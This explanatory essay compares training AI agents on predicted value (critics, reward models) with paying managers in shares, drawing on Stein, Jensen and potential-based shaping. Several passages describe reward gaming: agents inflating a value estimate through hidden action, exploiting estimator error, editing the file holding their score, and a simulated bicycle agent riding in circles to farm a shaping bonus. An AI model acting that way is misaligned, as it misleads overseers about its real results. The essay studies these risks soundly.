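# Training agents against predicted future value instead of realized outcomes

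## What it means to reward an agent for a forecast of value

Most reward schemes, whether for people or AI systems, reward an agent for results. Some reward it for predicted results instead, because the actual results arrive too late or cost too much to measure. Executives who hold shares in their company work under such a scheme, since a share price is roughly a forecast of future profits. Many AI systems are also trained this way, using a second program that predicts how well each action will turn out. In both cases, the agent might learn only to raise the predictions rather than to produce better results.

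Suppose a plant brings in most of a company's profit, and its manager's bonus depends on the company's share price at the end of the year. The machines are due for an overhaul, which costs money now and prevents breakdowns later. If the manager skips it, this year's profit goes up and later profits go down by more. Investors see only the accounts, and because good years have usually been followed by more good years, they raise their forecast. The share price rises, and the manager collects a bonus for a plant that is worth less than it was, even though the accounts are correct and nobody has lied. Investors who know that managers do this will discount every good year a little, but in the model in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), managers still raise current profit at the expense of later profit.

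Financial executives describe doing much the same. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 of them, and 78% would give up economic value for smoother earnings. Their main reasons for meeting earnings targets were the share price and their own careers and reputations. Duke Fuqua's *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, which summarizes the survey, reports that companies deferred maintenance, among other measures, and that 55% of the executives would delay starting a project to avoid missing a target, even at a loss of value. Only about one in ten of the executives approached filled in the questionnaire, so the percentages are rough, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate a habit that reflects badly on them.

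### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. For the plant, a step is a year, and the owners would count that year's profit as the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from some time *t* onward. Later rewards usually count for less, because discounting multiplies each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

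Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a profit of 100 counts as 100 if it comes at the next step, 90 one step later, and 81 one step after that.

Nobody knows the return until the rewards have come in. One can ask beforehand how large it will be on average, and that average is the value of the present state *s*:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The E stands for the expectation over everything that might happen from *s* onward if the agent keeps to its current policy, or way of acting. A state with a lower reward can have a higher value. For example, a plant that has stopped for its overhaul earns nothing this month but has a higher value than one that skipped the overhaul and is making good profits.

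The value of a state depends on the world and the agent's policy. Rewarding an agent for value means rewarding it according to an estimate, written V(s), which may come from a stock market, a human rater or a learned program. A program that learns to predict value, and whose predictions then train the agent, is called a critic, and the agent is called the actor. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), the critic estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. A reward model instead learns to predict people's judgements of samples of the agent's behaviour, and its scores serve as the agent's reward. Another AI can make the judgements in place of people. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed this arrangement for tasks that have no built-in score,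 such as running a business.

A critic can learn by waiting: it makes a forecast, the rewards come in, and training moves the forecast toward the return. It can also learn sooner, from the gap between one forecast and the next. Arbital's *Reward engineering* describes the method as learning to predict the future "by predicting tomorrow's prediction". The gap is the temporal-difference error:

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

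The temporal-difference error is the reward just received, plus the discounted new forecast, minus the old forecast. Bootstrapping means using a prediction of later rewards in place of the rewards themselves.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a drive home from the office, with elapsed minutes as the rewards and no discounting. The driver first expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining and the driver expects to need 35 more, so the first error is 5 + 35 − 30, or +10. The highway is faster than expected, which gives an error of −5. A slow truck on a narrow road then gives an error of +5, and another of +3 further on. The trip takes 43 minutes, 13 more than the first forecast, and the errors also sum to 13. In general, the discounted errors add up to the return minus the first forecast, as long as the forecasting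 rule stays fixed during the trip.

### Why anyone trains on forecasts

The driver could have made each of those corrections on the road. A driver who is stuck in traffic after 25 minutes, with perhaps 25 more to go, already knows that the 30-minute estimate was too low and can learn from the error before getting home. Learning early saves little time on a drive, but the full consequences of skipping an overhaul at a plant may take ten years to appear, and the manager may have retired by then.

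Realized outcomes, the actual results of an action, also depend a good deal on luck. At the highway exit, the driver expected 15 more minutes and needed 23. A learner that waits for the outcome and corrects its estimate by half the error would now expect 19 minutes from that exit because of one truck. A forecast built on many earlier trips averages over such delays, so it gives the learner a steadier target if it is reasonably accurate.

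Even an accessible objective can also be impractical to consult often. An artificial agent can need weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, and Leike and colleagues point out that no user could practically give feedback on every interaction. A simple proposal on Arbital for such cases is to train a learner to predict human judgements and use its predictions in place of real feedback.

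Sparse feedback makes matters worse. A game of Go ends in one win or loss after a long series of moves, and the result alone is a poor guide to which moves earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A forecast of the winning chances after every move gives the player something to learn from each time. But Leike and colleagues see a drawback in having a person supply that forecast, because to rate actions by their value, the person must already know roughly how to do the task well. Judging an outcome only requires recognising a good one, so they would rather leave the agent to work out which actions led there.

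### How a forecast enters an agent's pay

A forecast can enter training in three places, each of which creates different incentives, so a result about one may not apply to the others.

The forecast can itself be the reward that the agent receives at every step and accumulates. A designer might choose this deliberately, to give credit for progress, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how it can also happen by accident. Reward models often learn from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, and the common method assumes that people pick the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider what happens after the clip. Someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream to stay healthy. If people in fact judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, then with single-step clips and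 enough data, the method recovers value, up to a constant, instead of reward. With longer clips it recovers a mixture of the two. The paper calls treating value as reward "conflation".

Under cut-off pay, the agent keeps its real rewards up to some step *n*, and a single forecast stands in for everything after it:

R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV(Sₙ)

An owner who draws dividends for *n* years and then sells the shares receives *n* years of realized rewards plus a price based on the forecast value of the rest. Marklund and colleagues call the undiscounted version of this sum the bootstrapped return, and they also use it to model how people judge a clip of an agent's behavior. The switch from realized rewards to a forecast can come very early. An actor that learns only by raising its critic's estimate of each action gets no realized reward directly, and much the same is true of a chatbot that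 receives one score from a reward model for a finished answer.

One way to reward an agent for a forecast is to give it the change in the forecast from one step to the next, γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), usually in addition to the real reward. The sum of the two is the temporal-difference error, which many actor-critic methods use to make an action more likely when the error is positive and less likely when it is negative.

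A made-up case shows how far apart these are. Two companies start with a share price of 100 and pay no dividends. At one of them the manager skips maintenance, the price stands at 120 for four years, and then the machines fail and it drops to 80. At the other the price stays at 100 throughout. Without discounting, each manager's total pay per share comes to this:

| Form of pay | Skipped maintenance, leaves after year 4 | Steady, leaves after year 4 | Skipped maintenance, leaves after year 5 | Steady, leaves after year 5 |
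|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 480 | 400 | 560 | 500 |
| Cut-off | 120 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Change | +20 | 0 | −20 | 0 |

With summed pay, the manager who skipped maintenance still earns more overall, despite the collapse, because four years of high forecasts outweigh one bad year. With change pay, the same manager loses more in year 5 than they earned in the previous four years. Cut-off pay and change pay differ only by the starting price of 100, which neither manager can influence, so they rank the two managers the same way. Under either of these, a manager who can leave in year 4 earns more by skipping maintenance.

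In the bottom row, the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the changes over *n* steps sum to γⁿV(Sₙ) − V(S₀). If no rewards remain after step *n*, V(Sₙ) is zero and the sum is −V(S₀), which the agent cannot alter. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a paper on adding extra rewards to speed up learning, shows more generally that a bonus equal to the difference in any function of the state before and after a step leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other addition may lead to a worse policy unless one makes further assumptions about the task. A forecast that enters as a change can therefore be badly wrong and still leave the best policy unchanged, as long as the agent's rewards are counted to the end, though it can slow learning.

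### How an estimate comes to exceed value

Inflation means raising the estimate of value without raising value itself, or while lowering it. The plant manager inflates the estimate through hidden action that changes the information reaching the estimator. Investors may be forecasting as well as anyone could from the accounts, and the problem is what the accounts leave out.

Selected error can occur without the agent concealing anything or knowing about it. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 100, and an estimator independently rates each one at either 90 or 110 with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, but training that favours the highest estimate will settle on an action rated 110 in all but about one case in a thousand, and that rating is 10 too high. Learned critics can make errors like these, and the more strongly training optimizes for high estimates, the more of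 these errors it can find.

Imagining that the estimator had the missing facts helps distinguish hidden action from selected error. Investors who saw the maintenance log would value the shares lower, so that case is hidden action. The example of the ten actions is selected error, because there are no hidden facts to reveal and only a more accurate estimator would help. Real cases can involve both.

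An agent can also tamper with the estimator. A manager might bribe an analyst, or a program might edit the file that holds its score. Tampering is largely a security problem, and it would also threaten rewards based on measured outcomes. The discussion below covers hidden action and selected error.

### Four views

People who have thought about such schemes disagree about whether they are safe, and their positions come down to four:

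- An accurate estimate is a safe reward, because the only way to raise a correct forecast of value is to raise value.
- Agents will inflate even an estimate that is right on average, because each of them still gains by improving the signals from which others infer value.
- Predictions are safer to reward than outcomes, because an agent that depends on an overseer's forecast gains nothing from a plan whose merits the overseer cannot see in advance.
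- Judgement should wait until the evaluator has seen the consequences, real or simulated, because only then does looking good depend on what the action did.

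## The view that an accurate estimate is a safe reward

In the 1980s, American managers often complained that pressure from the stock market kept them from planning for the long run. Michael Jensen, an economist at Harvard, disagreed. In a 1986 article that Stein quotes, he granted that some managers raise current profit at the expense of the future. He thought some do this because they own few shares and collect bonuses for accounting profit instead of for the company's value, and others because they misunderstand what moves share prices. By this account, a manager who owns plenty of shares and understands the market has no reason to be shortsighted.

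The diagnosis depends on the argument, as Stein summarizes it, that inflated earnings are unlikely to fool investors systematically, so a manager who acts against the company's long-run interest will only lower the share price. If a plant manager skips an overhaul, investors will expect later breakdowns, weigh their cost against this year's extra profit, and value the shares lower.

By the same reasoning, a manager who invests is rewarded. Froot, Perold and Stein, in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, imagine a company that announces it will spend $100 million on modernizing a plant. The savings start only after two years, but they are worth $300 million in today's money. Investors who understand the plan add the difference, $200 million, to the company's market value on the day of the announcement. Because the price already includes the future savings, a shareholder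 who means to sell next week gains as much as one who will hold for ten years.

### The evidence from share prices

Jensen had much more evidence about investors than about managers. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, a 1987 paper that repeats much of the earlier argument, he conceded that there was little formal evidence on whether managers are shortsighted, but he saw plenty of evidence that markets are not. Some shares sell at far higher multiples of current profit than others, which would make no sense if investors looked only at current profit. Investors also kept buying shares in biotechnology companies and other start-ups with hardly any earnings, such as Genentech. Jensen also cited a US Securities and Exchange Commission study of 324 firms, which found that share prices rose when companies announced more spending on research and development, and that companies that spent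 heavily on research were no more likely to be taken over.

The most detailed evidence came from *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (McConnell and Muscarella, 1985). The paper examined 658 announcements of company-wide investment budgets from 1975 to 1981 and compared each company's share return over the two days around the announcement with its return over an ordinary two days.

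| Announcement | Number | Two-day return | Ordinary two-day return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial company raises its budget | 427 | +1.21% | +0.19% |
| Industrial company cuts its budget | 120 | −1.52% | +0.16% |
| Utility raises its budget | 83 | −0.09% | +0.15% |
| Utility cuts its budget | 28 | −0.13% | +0.16% |

The utilities serve as a check because regulators are supposed to set their prices so that they earn only the return investors require. If so, a bigger budget adds nothing to a utility's value, and its share price should not change. The small differences in the utilities' rows could be due to chance, while those for industrial companies are much too large for that. Investors did not welcome all spending, since shares fell by 0.55% on average when companies raised budgets for exploration and development, mostly of oil and gas fields. McConnell and Muscarella thought this might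 mean that oil companies were investing too much.

Investors may instead be responding to news about current earnings, since a company may raise its investment budget because business is going well. McConnell and Muscarella could not rule this out, though they noted that a utility's budget should carry the same news, yet its shares barely moved. Shenoy and Vafeas, in *An empirical investigation of capital expenditure announcements*, later confirmed that share prices move in the same direction as announced budgets, but they could not entirely rule out a signaling explanation either.

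According to Stein, Jensen concluded from the announcement study in his 1986 article that the market is not shortsighted, and that managers who want a high share price therefore have no reason to hold back investment. The 1987 paper draws only the conclusion about the market. Stein accepted that investors value the future but rejected the inference about managers.

His objection concerns the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which a manager will approve a project. Suppose investors require 10% a year, but a manager who is worried about this year's profit insists on 20%. Any project this manager announces will turn 100 today into at least 120 in a year. Discounted at the investors' 10%, that is worth about 109 now, so the announcement should add at least 9 to the company's value. A manager who approved everything above 10% would sometimes announce projects that add almost nothing. Investors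 therefore respond better, on average, to announcements from the manager who invests too little. That manager rejects projects that would have returned between 10% and 20%, so they never appear in a study of announcements.

McConnell and Muscarella tested their hypothesis mainly against the rival view that managers invest too much in order to build empires, which would make share prices fall when budgets rise. Their results count against that view for most industries, but leave open whether managers invest too little. Their sample also includes only spending that companies announced, so it leaves out unannounced decisions to skip an overhaul. Only eight of the 658 announcements were mainly about research and development, and in those cases the shares moved no more than usual.

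Stein also answered the point about start-ups, arguing that the temptation to inflate current earnings depends on how much investors infer from them. When a company's future depends on a drug it has yet to develop, investors learn very little from this year's loss, so the manager gains little by shrinking it. At a mature manufacturer, this year's profit is a good guide to next year's, so the temptation is larger. A money manager told Stein the analysts' joke about high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." High prices for companies like Genentech therefore show that investors can look far ahead, but they are poor evidence about the pressures on an established company.

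### What efficient prices guarantee

A proof also supports this view, but its assumptions are demanding. *The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, models a firm that passes between two groups of owners. The first group decides how much capital *k* to invest, at a cost C(k). News about the firm's prospects then arrives, and the first owners either sell the firm or, if nobody will pay a positive price, close it. The second group hires workers and collects the dividends. The first owners never receive a dividend, so their only reward is the sale price, which is a forecast of the firm's dividends.

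They keep investing until one more unit of capital costs as much as they expect to sell it for:

C′(k) = E[max(0, P)]

Here C′(k) is the cost of the extra unit and P is the price per unit of capital once the news is out. The zero is there because the owners can close the firm instead of selling it. The investment that is best for the two groups together satisfies a slightly different condition:

C′(k) = E[D]

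D is the dividend per unit of capital, after wages, that one should expect given the news. Suppose that P equals D for any news and any hiring plan. Since D is always positive in the model, the first owners never close the firm, and the two conditions become the same. Both groups also want the same number of workers. Owners who care only about the sale price therefore make the same choices as a planner who cares about the dividends.

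Hellwig's buyers, however, can see how much the sellers invested, and the price responds to it. The model does not include machines being neglected in secret. It shows that correct prices are enough for good planning when the important decisions are visible, but this result does not apply to Stein's case, where decisions are hidden.

Most of the paper is about what happens when prices are wrong. Except by coincidence, some other plan would then make both groups of owners better off. The losses can be large even when prices are nearly right, if firms respond strongly enough to them. In the version Hellwig works out in detail, some traders have private information but can buy only a limited amount, others trade for reasons unrelated to the firm, and the resulting price overreacts to news.

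Suppose a plant is equally likely to be worth 140 after good news or 20 after bad news, so its average value is 80. Investors overreact to the news and value it at 170 or −10. (The negative figure means they expect wages to exceed revenue.) Their valuations are still right on average. After good news the first owners can sell the plant for 170, but after bad news they find no buyer and close it. They therefore expect to receive 85 on average and would spend up to that much on building the plant. But what they build is worth only 70 on average, because closing it after bad news destroys a plant worth 20. A forecast that is right on average still leads the owners to overspend on the plant and close it too readily, because they gain when investors overvalue it and can close it when investors undervalue it.

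### Changes in an estimate cancel

Rewarding an agent for changes in estimated value does not require an accurate estimate, as long as the agent stays to the end of the episode. Suppose an agent passes through states with estimated values of 2, 5, 3 and 0, finishing at the 0, and receives each change as a bonus on top of its real rewards. Without discounting, the bonuses are +3, −2 and −3, which sum to −2. If the middle estimates were 9 and 1 instead, the bonuses would be +7, −8 and −1, which also sum to −2. The total bonus is the same on every path from the same starting state to an end valued at 0, so the real rewards alone determine which path is best.

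An agent can exploit a bonus that rewards progress without penalizing setbacks. Lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal. If they had rewarded the change in its estimated progress instead, the penalty for the second half of each lap would have cancelled the reward for the first.

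Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 1999, and the proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the best average return an agent can get after taking action *a* in state *s*. It equals the next reward plus the discounted best return from the next state, *s′*, where the agent chooses its next action, *a′*:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Subtract the estimate V(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γV(s′) on the right:

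Q(s, a) − V(s) = E[R + γV(s′) − V(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − V(s′))]

The second equation has the same form as the first, with the bonus γV(s′) − V(s) added to the reward R, and Q replaced by Q − V. So Q − V is the best average return in the problem with the bonus. In any given state, V(s) is the same for every action, so subtracting it cannot change which action is best. The argument does not assume that V is a good estimate.

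No other kind of added reward has this guarantee, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that this holds even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment behaves. The paper also cites work that lets the estimate change over time, which matters for a comparison with markets because investors revise their methods as they learn.

If the agent stops after the first step, when the estimate has risen from 2 to 5, it keeps its +3. The cancellation then fails, and any action that raises the next estimate looks good. The theorem excludes this case by requiring, when there is no discounting, that the estimate be zero wherever the agent finishes. An agent that stops at 5 would then receive a final reward of −5, which brings its total back to −2. A manager who sells shares at their peak price and leaves faces no such deduction, because the buyers bear the loss when the price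 falls.

If the estimate is exact, it does no harm for the agent to leave early. When V(s) is the true value of each state under the best policy, Q − V is zero for the best action and negative for every other. Q − V is also the average reward, including the bonus, from the next step alone, so an agent that cares only about that step will still choose correctly. This is another form of Jensen's argument, in which a manager who plans to sell tomorrow still chooses well because the market has already priced in the consequences. If the agent stays to the end, even a bad estimate does no harm.

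### Programs that pay one another

In practice estimates are inexact and agents do leave. Some software economies deal with this by charging the estimator for its mistakes. In the 1980s the computer scientist John Holland designed a learning system built from many simple if-then rules. Rules that fit the current situation bid for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them. A reward from outside goes to the rules active at that moment. Holland called the scheme the bucket brigade, because money passes back along the chain of rules like buckets along a line of people at a fire. A rule that acts early can earn money without waiting for the final reward, as long as the next rule will pay for the situation the early rule created.

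In Eric Baum's Hayek machine, from the late 1990s, programs bid at auction for control of a task. The highest bidder buys control from the current owner. The winner acts, keeps any reward that comes in, and sells control at the next auction. Suppose one program buys control for 60, makes some progress, and sells it for 75 to a second program, which finishes the task and collects 100. The first program earns 15 and the second 25. Each program's profit is its reward plus the next bid minus its own bid. If we treat the bids as forecasts, this profit is the temporal-difference error without discounting.

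Like the manager who sells, each of these programs leaves before the final result. Suppose the first program only makes the task look nearly finished. The second pays 75, makes no progress and receives nothing. The first keeps its profit, but the second loses 75 because its bid was a mistaken forecast. If the second program keeps bidding this way, it will run out of money, and bidders with better forecasts will win the later auctions. Making the task look nearly finished will then no longer be profitable. Baum and Igor Durdanovic built an economy of this kind that started from random code and learned to solve puzzles that involved stacking blocks up to 200 high.

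Baum thought such an economy must meet two conditions. The first is property rights, meaning that only one program owns the task at a time, and others must buy it before they can act on it or collect money from it. The second is conservation of money, meaning that programs may pass money to one another, but new money comes only from the outside reward. He thought systems like Holland's had difficulty building long chains of cooperating rules because they violated these conditions. In Holland's design, several rules can act at once and share the proceeds, so a useless rule can profit from useful ones active at the same time. A violation of conservation is just as easy to exploit. If a sale credited the seller with more than the buyer paid, two programs could grow rich by selling the task back and forth without making progress on it.

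### What the view needs

An estimator can keep an agent honest only about what the estimator can observe. Froot and colleagues illustrate this with two companies that each consider spending $100 million on research that will bring in $300 million. At one, shareholders understand the research as well as the managers do, and the company's market value rises by $200 million. At the other, shareholders see only that earnings have dropped by $100 million. They reasonably suspect that the existing business is in decline, so the share price may fall. The investment is equally good in both cases, but only the first company's managers can make it without worrying about the share price.

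When the estimator lacks information, the agent has to keep a stake in the outcome until events correct the estimate. Froot and colleagues therefore recommend that companies which tie pay to the share price do so over a long horizon. The right length depends on the decision. A manager who must hold shares for three years will lose money if a neglected machine breaks down within a year, but three years is too short for damage that takes ten to appear. Shareholders may not insist on a longer period, since Froot and colleagues report that the average share on the New York Stock Exchange changed hands about every two years.

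Someone must also lose from a wrong estimate and be able to correct it. Jensen relied on takeovers for part of this discipline. If bad management lowers a company's share price, an outsider can buy the company, run it better and keep the gain. But takeovers can't correct a price that is too high because, as Jensen (2004) pointed out in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, nobody can make money by buying an overvalued company and bringing its price down. He was puzzled that short sellers, who profit when a price falls, had not solved the problem either.

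By then Jensen had watched the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. He guessed that it was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and he argued that its managers destroyed the $30 billion in trying to justify the other $40 billion. They hid debts, manipulated the accounts and promoted ventures that could not deliver. He now wrote that paying the managers of an overvalued company in shares makes the problem worse. He also thought that shares can become overvalued even when investors are rational and the market makes proper use of all public information, if the managers know something that the public does not.

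## The view that agents inflate even an estimate that is right on average

Jensen came to worry about managers who know more than the public about what their company is worth. In Stein's 1989 model, managers have no such knowledge, and investors make the best possible use of the accounts, so share prices are right on average. The managers still give up good investments every year because investors cannot see them do it. Economists call this signal jamming, which means taking a hidden, costly action to improve the signal from which others infer value.

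### Lasting profit and passing luck

In this model, a company's yearly earnings before any manipulation, which Stein calls natural earnings, are the sum of two parts. The permanent part changes by a random amount each year, and each change lasts. The transitory part is luck that affects only one year. Nobody, including the manager, can see how much of a year's natural earnings will last.

The manager can raise this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's. No bank is involved: the manager skips an overhaul, sells an asset too early or drops a promising project. If *b* is the amount this adds to earnings now, and c(b) is the amount missing from earnings a year later, the company reports

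eₜ = nₜ + bₜ − c(bₜ₋₁)

where *n* stands for natural earnings. A sensible manager sacrifices the least valuable project first, so each further dollar costs more than the last. To put numbers on this, let investors require a return *r* of 10% a year, and let c(b) be 1.1b + b²/2, in dollars per share. The first few cents cost little more than ordinary interest. Borrowing a whole dollar costs $1.60 next year, and borrowing two costs $4.20. Shareholders do best if the manager borrows nothing.

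Investors see only reported earnings. They know how much managers usually borrow, so they correct for it and arrive at an estimate of natural earnings. They then estimate the permanent part as a weighted average of this year's figure and earlier ones. The weight on this year, α, depends on *k*, the variance of the permanent changes divided by the variance of the luck:

α = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

If earnings are mostly luck, *k* is near zero and so is α, because investors learn very little from one good year. If most changes last, α is close to 1. When *k* is 0.5, α is also 0.5, so a dollar of unexpected earnings raises the estimate of permanent earnings by 50 cents. An extra 50 cents a year, forever, is worth $5 at a 10% discount rate, so the share price rises by $5.

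### How much the manager borrows

The company pays out all its earnings as a dividend. The manager then sells a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keeps the rest. For each share the manager starts with, the part of their income that this year's borrowing can affect is

eₜ + πPₜ + (1 − π)eₜ₊₁/(1 + r)

Borrowing one more dollar changes each term. The dividend rises by 1. The price P rises by α/r, which adds πα/r to what the manager gets from selling. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), the cost of the last dollar borrowed, but the manager bears this only on the shares they kept, and a year later. The manager goes on borrowing until the gain equals the cost:

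1 + πα/r = (1 − π)c′(b)/(1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πα/r]

If the manager sells a fifth of the shares and α is 0.5, the first bracket is 1.1/0.8, or 1.375, and the second is 2. So c′(b) is 2.75, compared with the efficient value of 1.10. With the cost function above, c′(b) is 1.1 + b, so the manager borrows $1.65 a share every year and gives up about $3.18 a share the year after. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple but are unrealistic, since they imply that the manager turns down projects returning less than 175%.

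Once this borrowing is routine, each year's earnings gain $1.65 a share borrowed from the next year and lose the $3.18 owed for the last, so the company reports about $1.53 less than its natural earnings. About 17 cents of that is ordinary interest on the $1.65 that shareholders received at the start, and the other $1.36 is waste. Investors who know this add $1.53 back to work out natural earnings, then subtract it again when they forecast dividends. If natural earnings average $20, the shares sell for about $184.70, compared with $200 if nobody borrowed.

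### Why one honest year does not pay

The manager owns shares too, and would prefer the $200. But if the manager decides on their own to stop borrowing for a year, they report earnings of $16.82 instead of the usual $18.47. Investors add back $1.53 as always, conclude that natural earnings were only $18.35, and lower their estimate of permanent earnings from $20 to about $19.18. The share price falls by $8.25, to about $176.50.

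For each share they started with, the manager has lost $1.65 in dividends, and another $1.65 because the fifth of the holding they sold fetched $8.25 less per share. Next year's earnings will be $3.18 a share higher than they would have been, but the manager collects this only on the four-fifths they kept, so the gain is worth $2.31 today. Being honest for the year costs the manager about $1 per original share, although it makes the company more valuable.

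A promise to stop borrowing does not help. If investors believed it, they would pay $200, and the manager could then borrow $1.65, raise the price by $8.25 and come out about $1 ahead. The manager gains the same amount by borrowing, whatever investors believe. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

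An accurate estimate is not a safe reward here, because investors' forecast is accurate only for the companies they see, whose managers all borrow $1.65 a year. If a manager stopped borrowing, the company's shares would be worth about $187.60, counting the repayment it would no longer have to make, but they would sell for $11 less. Investors never discover this error because no manager finds it worthwhile to stop.

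Signal jamming is not always wasteful. A new employee whose ability is unknown may work late to look talented. An employer who expects this from every new employee is not misled about anyone's talent, but the extra work still gets done. In Stein's model, the company loses because the hidden action destroys value.

### What makes inflation larger

Inflation grows with the share of stock that the manager sells and with the weight that investors put on current earnings. With the same cost function and a 10% return, the formula gives these amounts in dollars per share:

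| Fraction sold (π) | Weight on current earnings (α) | Borrowed each year | Earnings lost each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.83 | 4.28 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.75 | 4.06 |

A manager who sells no shares does not borrow, however much investors infer from a good year. A manager who does sell still borrows some when α is zero, because the manager collects the whole dividend now and the buyers bear a fifth of the repayment.

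Besides a literal sale, Stein reads the fraction π as the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to give up shares at the market price, or as the company's need to raise money by issuing new stock. On these readings, companies can reduce inflation by holding spare cash or by making themselves harder to take over, both of which Jensen saw as ways for managers to escape discipline. Stein cites a survey of about 500 American and Japanese companies in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. This difference fits the model, since Japanese companies faced little risk of hostile takeover at the time, but a ranking of objectives cannot show that anyone gave up a good investment.

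The formula also assumes that the manager sells once and then keeps the remaining shares forever. Stein concedes in a footnote that this is slightly inconsistent, since the same manager sells again a year later, and suggests picturing a succession of managers instead. Stein adds that the main results do not depend on this assumption. However, the size of the inflation does depend on it. If one manager expects to sell a fifth of their remaining shares every year, a dollar borrowed adds $1 to the earnings that investors see this year and takes c′(b) off what they see next year, when investors lower the price by the same rule they used to raise it. The manager will then have four-fifths as many shares, and the money comes a year later, so borrowing stops paying once c′(b) reaches 1.1/0.8, or 1.375. The manager now borrows 28 cents instead of $1.65, and α no longer affects the amount. A manager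 who received and sold the same number of shares every year, indefinitely, would not borrow at all. Most of the waste in the worked example therefore comes from managers who sell at the inflated price and have nothing left to sell when it falls.

### Which investments suffer

Managers gain nothing from cutting an investment that outsiders can identify, because investors then know why earnings rose. A new factory is therefore fairly safe from cuts. Stein's example of an investment that is harder to identify is a company assigning more staff to look after its clients, which builds loyalty but looks in the accounts like a rise in operating costs. Low prices can also be an investment, if the customers they attract later find it troublesome to switch. A manager under pressure to raise current earnings will then charge too much. The theory is hard to test because managers have the least reason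 to cut the spending that accounts record most clearly.

Stein describes the case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. By the end of 1984, Analog had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. It carried these stakes on its books at cost, so the firms' losses did not reduce its reported earnings until 1985, when a new accounting standard required it to include those losses. The subsidiary's annual investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. The timing suggests that reported earnings mattered to the managers, but this is only one company, and Analog listed the new expenses separately, where investors could see them. By the model's logic, that should have protected the investments from cuts.

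### Why clearer accounts can make it worse

In Stein's model, giving investors better information reduces the manager's waste only if it shows what the manager gave up to inflate earnings. Removing noise from earnings raises α, which increases the reward for inflating them. The manager then wastes more, even though investors learn more about the company's permanent earnings.

*The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2016) models this problem. A strong company can invest in something intangible, such as staff training, which adds to its long-run value but makes low earnings more likely. A weak company always has low earnings. If a strong company puts half its new capital into intangibles, it has a one-in-four chance of low earnings. If strong and weak companies are equally common, only one in five companies with low earnings is then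 strong, so investors who see low earnings mark the price down.

If the company could prove its long-run value to investors, the manager would invest efficiently. The manager would also invest efficiently if investors learned nothing, because low earnings could not then hurt the share price. Investment becomes inefficient when the company can prove its earnings but not the value of its training. More precise earnings reports then make prices more accurate but investment worse. Edmans and colleagues mention that Google declined to give earnings guidance when it went public because it thought guidance would encourage short-term thinking, and that Porsche accepted expulsion from a German share index in 2001 rather than report every quarter.

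Secrecy also makes it more expensive for a company to raise money. People who buy its shares fear that they will later have to sell to someone better informed, so they demand a larger stake for their money. A company may also find it hard to stay secretive. A manager who has promised vague reports will be tempted to publish a good figure precisely, and investors will then take any vague report as bad news. Edmans and colleagues conclude that regulators may sometimes do better to limit disclosure than to require more.

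### When the audience is an employer

A manager can have the same incentive without owning any shares. In *Managerial Incentives for Short-Term Results* (Narayanan, 1985), an estimate of the manager's ability affects their wages. Other people cannot see the information behind the manager's decisions, so a project that pays off quickly improves the manager's reputation and raises their wages sooner, even if a slower project would have been better for shareholders. As in Stein, the distortion favors quick profits. Narayanan finds that it is weaker when the manager is more experienced, the contract is longer or the firm is riskier. These results resemble the effect of α, since one year's profit should reveal less about a manager who has a long record or whose results depend heavily on luck.

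Hirshleifer (1993) reviews such models in *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* and calls the urge to make short-term indicators look better "visibility bias." Managers who care about their reputation also have reason to bring good news forward, delay bad news, and copy what the best managers do. Copying can raise or lower investment, depending on what good managers are known for.

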